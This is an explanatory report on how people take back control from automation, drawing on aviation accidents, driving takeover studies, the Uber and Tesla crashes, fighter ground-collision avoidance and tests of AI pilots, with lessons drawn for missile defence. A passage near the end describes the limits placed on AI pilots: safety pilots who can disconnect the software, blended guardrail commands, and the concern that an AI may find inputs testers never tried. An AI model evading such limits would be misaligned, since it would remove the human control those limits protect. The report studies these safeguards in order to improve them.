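After Strasbourg, Airbus changed the A320's display to show "-3300" in rate mode. The commission had also recommended showing the target on the pilot's main display and asked certification authorities to account for likely human error. The United States completed new standards for automatic flight guidance in 2006, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. A 2013 US rule required cockpit equipment to behave in ways crews could predict.

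The best evidence of a benefit comes from ground-proximity warning, which alerts a crew when the aircraft is about to hit terrain. The warning doesn't depend on the crew knowing which mode the autopilot is in. According to the FAA review, large US airliners flew into terrain while under control an average of 2.8 times a year in the five years before 1975, when the United States made the system mandatory. The review lists only three such crashes after 1978, one in 1985 and two in 1989. Better procedures may account for some of the improvement.

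The Strasbourg aircraft had no such system, although about 95 per cent of the aircraft covered by the international standard did. French tests in the 1970s had produced many false alarms. France decided not to require the equipment, and Air Inter chose not to fit it at that time. The airline had begun buying an improved version for its A320s but had not yet installed it. False alarms are a real problem, but the decision to avoid them also left the crew without a warning that could have interrupted the descent.

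Since 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls, partly because of accidents like Air France 447. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both angle sensors, act only once per event and leave the pilot enough control to overcome it. The FAA also required pilots to train in a simulator before flying the MAX again. A 2020 US law tightened the rules on what manufacturers must disclose to regulators and what they may assume about pilots' responses.

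In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates for newly built 737 MAX aircraft, a power it had withdrawn after the crashes. This concerned the inspection of finished aircraft, not cockpit design. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed its first detailed guidance for AI in aviation. It covers systems that assist people or work with them, and includes both human factors and software assurance.

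### What carries over to weapons

Military crews also have trouble with modes. An F-35 crashed in 2025 after its software wrongly switched to the control mode for an aircraft on the ground, and in 2017 sailors on USS John S. McCain lost track of which console controlled the steering. It is harder to say whether the remedies used in airliners would help a missile crew.

An airliner crew usually has minutes to deal with a problem and can often gain more time by climbing away or circling. The crews in the Strasbourg and San Francisco accidents had much less time, and Air France 447 stalled within a minute. Those times are close to the 55 seconds that a ship's crew has against the slower sea-skimming missile in the earlier example, but against the faster missile the crew has only 7 seconds. A remedy that requires people to notice a mode change, diagnose it and take over by hand will therefore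 often fail in missile defence, even if it works in a cockpit.

A flight crew in doubt about a landing can usually abandon it safely and try again. A missile crew has no equivalent safe default, because either firing or holding fire can be a fatal mistake. Switching off the automation when unsure is good advice in many cockpits, but it can't be a general rule for missile crews.

Weapons designers have less operating experience to learn from than airliner designers do. Airliners make millions of flights a year, and their recorders preserve both the automation's settings and the crew's conversation. Air-defence crews seldom fire in combat, and armed forces classify much of what happens when they do. Unless trainers include rare combinations of modes, routine exercises may also leave crews with false beliefs about the automation, as routine flying did for the pilots Sarter and Woods studied.

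Accident statistics are even less useful when there is an enemy. Ice forms regardless of how busy a crew is, but an opponent can jam a radar or send decoys at the busiest moment to create the conditions that the crew or software handles badly. Comparing two sensors would have exposed the false reading on the 737 MAX, but comparing two radars helps less if one jammer affects both or the same decoy resembles a missile on both.

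Rushby's method still works fairly well despite this difference, because it searches every modelled sequence of events, however unlikely, including any arranged by an enemy. A designer could use it to check whether a Patriot crew might believe the launchers were holding fire when returning one to ready would trigger a shot. The method suits firing modes because they are few and distinct. A machine-learning classifier has no comparable short list of states, though engineers can still check the firing logic that uses its output.

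Changes that take effect before an engagement begins transfer best. Designers can make two modes look different, remove transitions that crews don't expect and disclose every function that can act by itself. Commanders can make crews practise the rare combinations. An operator would learn more from a console message such as "will fire in 10 seconds unless stopped" than from the name of a mode, because the message shows what will happen if nobody acts.

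## How long people need to take back control: evidence from automated driving

Air accidents are too few and too varied to show how long people usually need to take over. Driving studies provide better measurements because researchers can interrupt hundreds of drivers in simulators and record thousands of takeovers on the road. With *partial automation*, such as Tesla's Autopilot, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and steps in when necessary, often without an alert. With *conditional automation*, the driver may read or watch a film until the car issues a *takeover request*, usually a sound and a message.

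### From the alert to control

A driver who is reading when the alert sounds has to notice it, look at the road, understand the traffic, choose whether to brake or steer, and act. These steps can overlap, and drivers often have their hands on the wheel before they understand much of the situation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites evidence that drivers take about the same time to get their hands and feet ready whatever the situation, perhaps because the movement is partly a reflex. The review therefore measures takeover time up to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually identify by a steering angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10 per cent of the way.

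UDV's *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers* reports a simulator experiment that German insurers ran with 60 people aged 20 to 76. The table gives the times 90 per cent of them needed after a drive with heavy distraction.

| What the driver had done | Time after the request |
|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3–4 seconds |
| Put hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 seconds |
| Switched off the automation | 7–8 seconds |
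| Glanced at the mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 seconds |

Some drivers therefore steered by hand for several seconds before checking what was behind them or how fast they were going. A glance at a mirror is only a rough sign that a driver understands the situation, but a driver who hasn't looked can't know whether the next lane is free.

Drivers also need time to steady the car. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control, though the slowest took 21.2 seconds to regain control after pressing it. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* mentions an experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing further to avoid a collision. Most studies measure only the time to the driver's first input, so their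 figures understate how long drivers take to regain effective control.

### What researchers have measured

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies, nearly all in simulators. Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to make their first input. This figure is the mean of 520 averages, one for each group and condition, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

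At 120 km/h (33.3 m/s), a car travels about 91 m during the average response time of 2.72 seconds. If the driver then brakes at 7 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road, the car needs another 79 m. The total is about 170 m, so the driver could not stop in time for an obstacle 150 m away.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how conditions change the average time. Their model predicts 2.15 seconds in an urgent situation with an audible alert, a driver watching a fixed screen and no other traffic nearby. Holding a device multiplies this by 1.26 and nearby traffic multiplies it by 1.20, so a driver holding a phone near other traffic would need about 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 = 3.25 seconds. Age made no consistent difference.

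Drivers responded about a second faster the second time they took over in an experiment. Most of the studies tested each driver more than once, so the average response time is probably shorter than it would be for someone whose car fails for the first time in months.

People also take longer to resume control when they are under no time pressure. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to resume control without time pressure, after either reading a newspaper or monitoring the car. The times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At the simulated speed of 70 mph, a car travels about 60 to 800 m in that time. Drivers who had been reading were slower, and their times varied more. Many of these drivers could surely have acted sooner, so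 25.7 seconds isn't the limit of human ability. But the range does show that a system designed around the average time can leave the slowest people far too little time.

A later experiment tried to find out how much time drivers want once they have control. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, gave 57 drivers a fixed 7 seconds to avoid a collision. Nobody crashed, but in denser traffic the drivers braked harder and came closer to colliding. Drivers performed best when 5 to 6 seconds remained after their first conscious input. However, every driver had 7 seconds in total, so those with 5 to 6 left were the ones who had responded within 2. Their better results may be due to quicker drivers and easier situations as much as to the extra time.

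The study proposes adding 6.35 seconds to the predicted takeover time when the prediction is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds otherwise. For the average driver in the 2019 analysis, the total is about 9 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 250 m. Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers 10 seconds to take over.

### Danger can grow after the driver takes over

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers of partly automated cars. They examined 2,031 in which the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of these, the minimum *time to collision* was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before it.

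Time to collision is the gap s divided by the closing speed c. Once the driver brakes, it changes at the rate

−1 + s·b/c²

where b is how much harder the car is braking than the vehicle ahead. The margin improves only when b exceeds c²/s. With a 30 m gap and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the time to collision is 3 seconds and the driver needs more than 3.3 m/s² of extra braking. A driver who brakes at 2 m/s² has taken over, and is still losing time.

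When drivers braked, the average margin reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Half of the conflicts ended within about 2.1 seconds, but Wang and Zhou estimate that a quarter lasted more than five seconds. Some of the decline in the margin would have happened with any driver, because people tend to step in when a situation is already getting worse.

Nearly two-thirds of the drivers who braked or steered began before the automation disengaged, so most of them were watching. Drivers who wait for a warning may not have time to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes real-vehicle tests in which two cars warned the driver only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving their lane, about a fifth of the average takeover time.

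### Vigilance, skill and the price of good automation

Drivers who have to catch such failures unaided must keep watching, which people do badly. During the Second World War the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed submarines. He had volunteers watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report the occasional double jump. Their detection rate fell noticeably within the first half hour. Air defence crews can wait far longer for something to happen. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* quotes Major General Michael Vane, who described the work after the 2003 Patriot shootings as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic".

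Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, including emergencies they couldn't foresee. Operators then lose the skills they no longer practise, although taking over from a failing system demands more skill than routine work. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice. An engineer at the helicopter maker Sikorsky described a similar approach to Breaking Defense when discussing cases his colleagues can't solve: "we just hand the control back to the human being".

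Some skills fade more than others. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots could still scan their instruments and fly by hand fairly well. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without the navigation display, working out the next step and recognising instrument failures. If missile crews are similar, practising which buttons to press won't preserve their ability to tell a false track from a real one.

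Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people performed worse when it failed. This loss was greatest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. The finding supports the common advice to automate data gathering and analysis more than decisions.

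Whether extra automation is worthwhile depends on how often it fails. Suppose it brings a gain g in each routine case and an additional loss L in each failure. It does more good than harm on average only if the proportion of cases in which it fails is below g/(g + L). If the loss from a failure is 1,000 times the gain from a routine case, the system must fail less than about once in 1,000 cases. Crews seldom know how often it will fail in combat, and an enemy will try to make it fail more often.

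### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The modified Volvo was driving itself at about 45 mph, with one operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
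|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 | The software reclassified her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | The classification alternated between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It reclassified her as unknown and planned to steer around her |
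| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle again, now fully in the car's path, and suppressed any response for one second |
| 0.2 | It began a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert |
| 0.02 | The operator turned the wheel, which disengaged the automation |
| 0.7 after impact | The operator braked |

The sensors had followed Herzberg for more than five seconds, but whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Each time, it treated her as a new object that seemed to be standing still or moving along the lane it was in. Its design also did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing.

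Uber had added the one-second suppression so that false detections wouldn't make the car brake violently. If the car had braked immediately at 7 m/s² from 43 mph, the impact speed would have been about 17 mph instead of 39. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The company relied on the operator to intervene, but the software gave her only 0.2 seconds' warning.

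The operator had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds and looked up about a second before impact. If an alert had sounded 5.2 seconds before impact, an average response time of 2.7 seconds would have left about 50 m, and the car needed about 29 m to stop. But software that sounded an alert for every unidentified object would produce a great many false alerts. An operator already watching the road was the more realistic safeguard, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

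The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of operators and its failure to counter their complacency. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### Tesla Autopilot and Ford BlueCruise

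Crashes in consumer cars show the same pattern on a larger scale. In April 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an Autopilot investigation that covered 956 reported crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before the crash. That is nearly twice the average takeover time, so reaction speed was probably not the main problem in those crashes. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on driver attention were too weak for a system that let drivers do so little.

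Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger reminders through a software update. NHTSA opened a new inquiry in April 2024 into whether the update worked, after cars that had received it crashed. In October 2025 the agency began examining nearly 2.9 million Teslas over traffic violations under the more ambitious Full Self-Driving system, which also needs a driver to supervise it.

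Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways but uses a camera to check where they are looking. NHTSA opened an investigation in April 2024, after two night-time crashes in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary cars and killed three people. In January 2025 the agency moved to an engineering analysis, which can precede a recall. It reported that, to limit false braking, the system ignores stationary objects detected at 62 mph or more. A driver who sees a stopped car 100 m ahead at that speed has 3.6 seconds to avoid it. Like Uber's suppression, this design reduces false alarms by leaving rare, dangerous cases to a person with little time to respond.

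### Does monitoring the driver help?

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems in 2024 and judged 11 of them poor. Many cars monitor attention by measuring force on the steering wheel, but a driver can apply that force while looking at a phone. Cameras that track the driver's eyes or head detect this distraction more directly.

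In another IIHS study, 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month learned to respond to reminders sooner. The number of reminders that escalated because a driver hadn't responded fell by 64 per cent between the first week and the last. But a driver can respond to a reminder and then go back to a phone, so fewer escalations don't necessarily mean more attention.

Drivers who are watching the road may still fail to take back control in time. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour before it met an obstacle that it would not avoid. Twenty-one of them crashed although they had seen the obstacle. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel but did not prevent these crashes, apparently because the drivers expected the car to avoid the obstacle.

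Monitoring therefore seems likely to help with distraction, as in Tempe, but much less with misplaced trust. A camera at a missile console could likewise show that an operator was looking at a track, but not whether the operator doubted its label.

### What the car does if nobody responds

The international rules for conditional automation require cars to handle drivers who don't respond. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorways, and a later amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h. The car has to keep driving after it asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request, in which it slows to a stop with its hazard lights on.

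At 130 km/h the car travels 361 m in those 10 seconds, then another 163 m before it stops if it brakes at the regulation's normal limit of 4 m/s². An obstacle can appear much closer than that, so the regulation also requires the car to make an emergency manoeuvre by itself when a collision is imminent, without waiting for the driver to take over.

Missile defence can't simply copy this division. Ten seconds is longer than the 7 seconds the ship's crew had against the faster sea-skimming missile, and the 12 to 15 seconds distracted drivers needed to check their surroundings would use up most or all of a destroyer captain's time against a ballistic missile. A missile crew also has no equivalent of stopping at the roadside, because holding fire can also get people killed. Choosing the default by type of target, as Patriot crews do, helps only if the software can distinguish the types. In Tempe,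 Uber's software repeatedly changed its classification of one pedestrian within four seconds.

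## Automatic recovery, flight control and AI pilots in military aircraft

Hard turns drain blood from a fighter pilot's brain. A pilot who blacks out can't respond to a takeover request and may be only seconds from the ground. Other pilots hit the ground while awake because they have lost track of which way is up or are concentrating on a target. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes of this kind, in which the aircraft itself is under control. The Air Force Research Laboratory has also put the share of F-16 losses at roughly half, perhaps because it counted different years or types of crash.

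The US military tried warnings and training before adopting automatic recovery. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that warnings fell short because false alarms reduce trust, an unconscious pilot can't respond, and a disoriented one may respond wrongly. In 2003 the Secretary of Defense ordered a 50 per cent cut in fatal aircraft mishaps. Trombetta (2016) reports in *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* that a Pentagon safety council then concluded that training alone could achieve no more. The Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, in September 2014, and the F-35 received it in 2019.

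### How Auto GCAS recovers a jet

The system repeats the first three of these steps throughout a flight, and normally never reaches the fourth.

1. It finds the jet's position and predicts the path the jet would follow if a recovery began now.
2. It compares that path with a stored map of ground heights.
3. If the path clears the ground by a set margin, it waits. Two arrowheads on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other as the margin shrinks.
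4. When a recovery can only just succeed, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.
5. Once the jet is clear of the ground, it returns control to the pilot.

Automatic recovery depends as much on the terrain map as on the prediction. Trombetta describes terrain data that a space shuttle collected by radar in 2000, with a vertical accuracy of about 9 m. One common version gives a height every 90 m. Over forest, the radar often measured the treetops instead of the ground, which makes a recovery start slightly early. Older maps, compiled from many sources, contained errors of hundreds of feet, enough to make a recovery start too late.

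The height a jet loses in a recovery is approximately

V·t·sin γ + (V²/g)·ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

V is the speed, γ the dive angle, t the time needed to roll level and begin the pull, g the acceleration due to gravity and n the strength of the pull in multiples of g. The first term is the height lost before the pull takes effect, and the second is the height lost while the aircraft levels out.

A jet diving at 30 degrees and 200 m/s, with t at 1.5 seconds and a 5-g pull, loses 150 m during t and another 134 m during the pull. Over flat ground, the system can therefore wait until the jet is 284 m up, or 2.8 seconds from impact. In a 60-degree dive, the recovery takes 740 m and has to start 4.3 seconds before impact. The height needed more than doubles, but the time rises by only half. This helps explain why the designers defined a premature recovery by time, whereas earlier projects had used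 height.

A warning has to come earlier than an automatic recovery because the pilot needs time to react. Allowing 2 seconds of reaction time in the 30-degree dive raises the alert to 484 m. A pilot who planned to pull out at 400 m would hear a false alarm on every such dive, while Auto GCAS would not intervene.

### Waiting as a way to limit false alarms

To find out how long the software should wait, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They also rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The *nuisance budget*, as Lyons and colleagues call it, is the time between the moment pilots stop considering a recovery premature and the last moment it can succeed. If pilots in the 30-degree dive accepted a recovery from 4.5 seconds before impact onwards, the budget would be 1.7 seconds, and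 the software would have to start the recovery within that time.

*Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) reports that researchers agree an acceptable recovery is "timely and aggressive". A gentle pull-up would have to start earlier, when the pilot might still be about to act.

The designers ranked three goals in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Pilots can switch the system off, so a version that intervenes too early may prevent fewer crashes than one that waits longer. Suppose the earlier version could prevent 98 per cent of ground collisions, but pilots left it on for only 80 per cent of their flying. It would prevent about 78 per cent. A later version that could prevent 90 per cent would save more people if pilots never switched it off.

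*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists requirements that follow from these goals. The pilot must be able to interrupt a recovery, start one manually, choose the level of protection and turn the system off. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a supporting subsystem has failed.

There was disagreement over how easily pilots should be able to interrupt an automatic recovery. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, an early test team let the pilot override the system at all times because pilots insisted on final authority. Extensive testing and talks with F-22 test pilots changed the team's attitude. One difficulty is that a disoriented pilot may push the stick the wrong way, so ordinary stick movements don't reliably show that the pilot has made a sound decision to take over.

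### What testing and the saves show

Edwards Air Force Base reports that a 2010 F-16 test project included more than 2,000 automatic recoveries and was followed by small changes to widen protection and reduce unnecessary activations. A research F-16 had made over 2,500 in earlier decades. Some flights tested whether the system would pull up without cause. On one, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, a crew flew low over the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada.

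Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably from an earlier count. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* also lists three F-22s saved, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020.

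Some of these pilots might have recovered unaided, but the unconscious ones probably would not have. Popular Science describes two pilots who blacked out over the same Nevada range. The system took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other, and both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped to finish the recovery.

The laboratory also says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of fatal F-16 ground collisions. Lyons and colleagues describe that figure as a design goal based on past accidents, so it isn't a measured success rate. Measuring one would require counting the equipped jets that still hit the ground, which a list of saves omits.

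Auto GCAS cannot prevent some crashes. An F-16 in South Korea partially lost power 11 seconds after take-off, and Auto GCAS failed along with the navigation system, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. In December 2025 the pilot of a Taiwanese F-16 without the system blacked out and fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before his wingman's radio calls woke him. The next month another Taiwanese F-16, also without the system, crashed into the sea. According to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former instructor cautioned against blaming the missing system, because it would not have worked if the jet's mission computer had failed.

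Taiwan asked for Auto GCAS after a fatal crash in 2018, but its older F-16s have analogue flight controls, and adapting the system took years. The defence minister promised the first installations by the end of 2026. Israel has also ordered it for its F-16s, according to Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026), and the US Navy will begin fitting it to Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

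### Why this is the strongest case for letting a machine act first

Pilots almost never intend to hit the ground, so ground-collision avoidance software doesn't have to judge what the pilot is trying to do. Terrain is fixed and undisguised, and engineers can test the system against the same terrain thousands of times. The system waits until the last moment to intervene, which gives a capable pilot every chance to act first. By then, a crash is almost certain without intervention, and the pilot is probably unable to prevent it.

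An unnecessary recovery also does little harm. It spoils an attack run or a training pass, but the pilot is flying again a few seconds later. A missile battery can't undo a mistaken shot, and its software has to identify whose aircraft it has detected, which is much harder than measuring the distance to a hillside. Auto GCAS therefore supports the case for automatic action against a known physical hazard when the response is brief and reversible, but it provides little evidence about automatic firing.

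The method doesn't suit every aircraft, because a fighter can escape almost any terrain with one hard pull but a transport plane can't. Trombetta tested software for heavy aircraft that predicts three or five escape paths, waits until all of them would hit the ground within a safety margin, and then flies the one that stays clear longest. A Learjet flew the manoeuvres against simulated terrain. He concluded that three paths could be enough if each included a climb.

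Pilots may also come to rely on the system too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who expects the system to intervene every time might fly more aggressively, and could use the arrowheads on the display to skim closer to the ground. They interviewed 15 test pilots, who know the system far better than most squadron pilots, so the interviews can't show how often this happens in service.

### The F-35 crash at Eielson

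On 28 January 2025, an F-35A crashed at Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska after its flight computers treated it as if it were on the ground. Pacific Air Forces released its investigation on 26 August (The Aviationist, *Hydraulic Fluid Contamination and Ice Buildup Led to January F-35A Crash*, 2025).

After take-off, in a temperature of about −18 °C, the nose landing gear did not retract properly. When the pilot lowered it again, the wheel stayed turned about 17 degrees to the left. The pilot circled near the base and spent about 50 minutes on a conference call with engineers from Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer. The pilot then made two touch-and-go landings, briefly putting the main wheels on the runway to try to straighten the nose wheel, but neither worked. As the jet climbed away after the second, its computers switched to the control laws for ground operation, and the jet became uncontrollable.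 The pilot ejected with minor injuries.

Investigators found that about a third of the fluid in the nose gear and the right main gear was water. The water had frozen and kept the main gear legs from extending fully after takeoff. An aircraft's *weight-on-wheels* sensors detect whether its weight is compressing the gear legs. At Eielson the legs really were compressed, so the sensors may have measured them correctly, and the error was to infer from this that the jet was on the ground.

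Once the software inferred that the jet was on the ground, it changed how the aircraft responded to the pilot. As with the 737 MAX, one kind of bad input was enough to trigger a dangerous automatic action. Adding more sensors of the same type would not have helped much, because the cold and the contaminated fluid could affect every landing-gear leg. Airspeed would not have reliably shown whether the jet was airborne either, since a jet in a touch-and-go rolls along the runway at flying speed. Measuring height above the ground might have revealed the error, but designers would also have to decide what the software should do if that instrument failed.

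The investigators criticised the base's storage and handling of hydraulic fluid, the maintainers' servicing of the landing gear, and decisions made on the conference call. Lockheed Martin had warned in an April 2024 maintenance newsletter that sensor problems in extreme cold could make the jet hard to control. The investigators believed that if the people on the call had consulted this guidance, they would probably have advised a full-stop landing or a controlled ejection instead of the second touch-and-go.

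During the call, the crew's advisers had far more time than any missile crew gets, but they used it to work on the stuck nose wheel. The more dangerous problem was a later mode change, which the pilot had no time to diagnose. Even knowing the correct mode would not have made the jet flyable.

### AI pilots and the limits around them

The Air Force tests AI pilots mainly on the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 whose computers can make it handle like other aircraft. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had AI software fly the X-62A in December 2022 and dogfight a crewed F-16 at close range in September 2023. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the software, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights. DARPA did not say which side won.

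The Air Force said the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second from meeting. A test pilot watching closely should react faster than the average driver's 2.7 seconds, but nobody can count on a safety pilot to correct a mistake at that range. The tests therefore also depended on agreed separation distances and on limits built into the aircraft.

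In a later project called Have Remy, AI practised evading simulated missiles. Engineers trained the software in simulation and chose the best versions to fly. Pilots took the X-62A up, used a tablet computer to hand control to the AI and stood by to take control back, according to SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'*.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested software that could set firmer limits. Like Auto GCAS, their system, called Guardrails, keeps predicting what would happen if the jet began a backup manoeuvre now, such as a return to level flight. Auto GCAS takes over completely when the margin runs out. Guardrails mixes the two sets of commands, which in the simplest form means

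command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

When the aircraft is far from any limit, λ is 0 and the pilot's command passes unchanged. When λ is 1, the backup manoeuvre has full control. Suppose the pilot is lowering the nose at 4 degrees per second near a minimum altitude, and the backup would raise it at 8 degrees per second. With λ at 0.25, the nose still drops, but at only 1 degree per second, and with λ at 0.5 it rises at 2 degrees per second.

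A human pilot flew 14 test scenarios over five flights and deliberately tried to exceed limits on g-force, altitude and position, but Guardrails kept the X-62A within them. The method is also meant to work for AI pilots, but an AI may find combinations of commands that a test pilot would never try. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the software's model of the aircraft is accurate. At Eielson, wrong information about whether the jet was flying would have made any such model unreliable.

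With blending, a pilot may not notice that the software is overruling a quarter of each command, whereas a sudden 5-g pull is hard to miss.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets, carrying sensors and missiles, that the US Air Force wants to fly alongside its fighters. The first two designs are General Atomics' YFQ-42A, which first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A, which followed in October. Anduril said its jet flew semi-autonomously from the first flight, with a person supervising it instead of steering with a stick and throttle.

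These aircraft have no safety pilot, so the X-62A's record applies to them only in part. A remote supervisor can't feel the aircraft start to behave abnormally and depends on a data link that an enemy can jam. If the link fails, the software needs a default action, such as circling or flying home.

The pilot in the nearby fighter is supposed to set tasks and decide on the use of weapons. *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power* (Visser, 2026) describes a hypothetical mission in which an F-35 leads Australian MQ-28 drones against enemy air defences. The drones find a new threat and recommend a different formation. The F-35 pilot weighs this against the mission, lets the drones choose their own small manoeuvres and keeps authority over lethal force. A test in December 2025 followed a similar division of work. According to Boeing, which makes the MQ-28, one of the drones destroyed a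 target drone with an air-to-air missile after receiving authorisation from a crewed radar aircraft.

Approving one shot at a target drone in a planned test is easier than supervising several aircraft while flying a fighter in combat, when the pilot may have only a moment to consider each recommendation.

### Measuring trust and workload

In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity in the Supervisory Control of Multiple Simulated Unmanned Air Vehicles*, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had 12 people supervise one, two or four simulated drones. The participants controlled the drones manually, approved the automation's proposals, or let it act unless they objected. The automation's advice was always right for half the participants and right 95 per cent of the time for the rest.

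Requiring approval had some clear performance advantages over both alternatives. But the effect of each arrangement on participants' ratings of workload and trust depended on the number of aircraft and the reliability of the advice. The experiment had only six people at each level of reliability, too few to determine which arrangement operators would trust most.

*Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Dixon, Wickens and Chang, 2005) describes an experiment in which 36 licensed pilots each flew missions with one and with two simulated drones while searching for targets and watching for system faults. An autopilot and an audible fault alert, both reliable in these trials, each reduced workload and improved performance, and the autopilot also helped the pilots find targets.

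When Dixon and Wickens made the fault alerts unreliable in a later experiment, operators responded more slowly to alerts that were often false. If the alerts tended to miss faults, operators watched the gauges themselves and did worse at their other tasks. The slower response to false alerts agrees with Lyons and colleagues' study of the 15 Auto GCAS test pilots, which found that avoiding false alarms did most to build trust. The pilots also valued the system's record in testing, the arrowheads that showed when it was about to act, and a pull-up that resembled their own.

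DARPA's researchers tried to use pilots' behaviour to measure their trust in AI dogfighting. They put pilots in a jet trainer and gave them a battle-management task while an AI handled the manoeuvring. The researchers compared how often the pilots looked up to check on the AI with how long they spent on the task. Pilots may check less often because they trust the AI or because the task has become too demanding.

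## Automatic protection, target recognition and steering control in vehicles and ships

Auto GCAS takes over in the last few seconds before a jet would hit the ground. Active protection systems on tanks and other vehicles have even less time to stop an incoming rocket. The best known is Trophy, made by the Israeli company Rafael. Israeli forces have used it since 2011, and the US Army has bought it for its Abrams tanks.

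### How Trophy intercepts a rocket

Leonardo DRS's *TROPHY Active Protection and Hostile Fire Detection System for Armored Vehicles* (2019) lists four stages: detecting the threat, tracking it, activating a countermeasure and neutralising the threat. Radar panels on the turret detect the incoming object. The software then works out whether it will hit the vehicle, because the system is meant to fire only at objects that endanger the vehicle.

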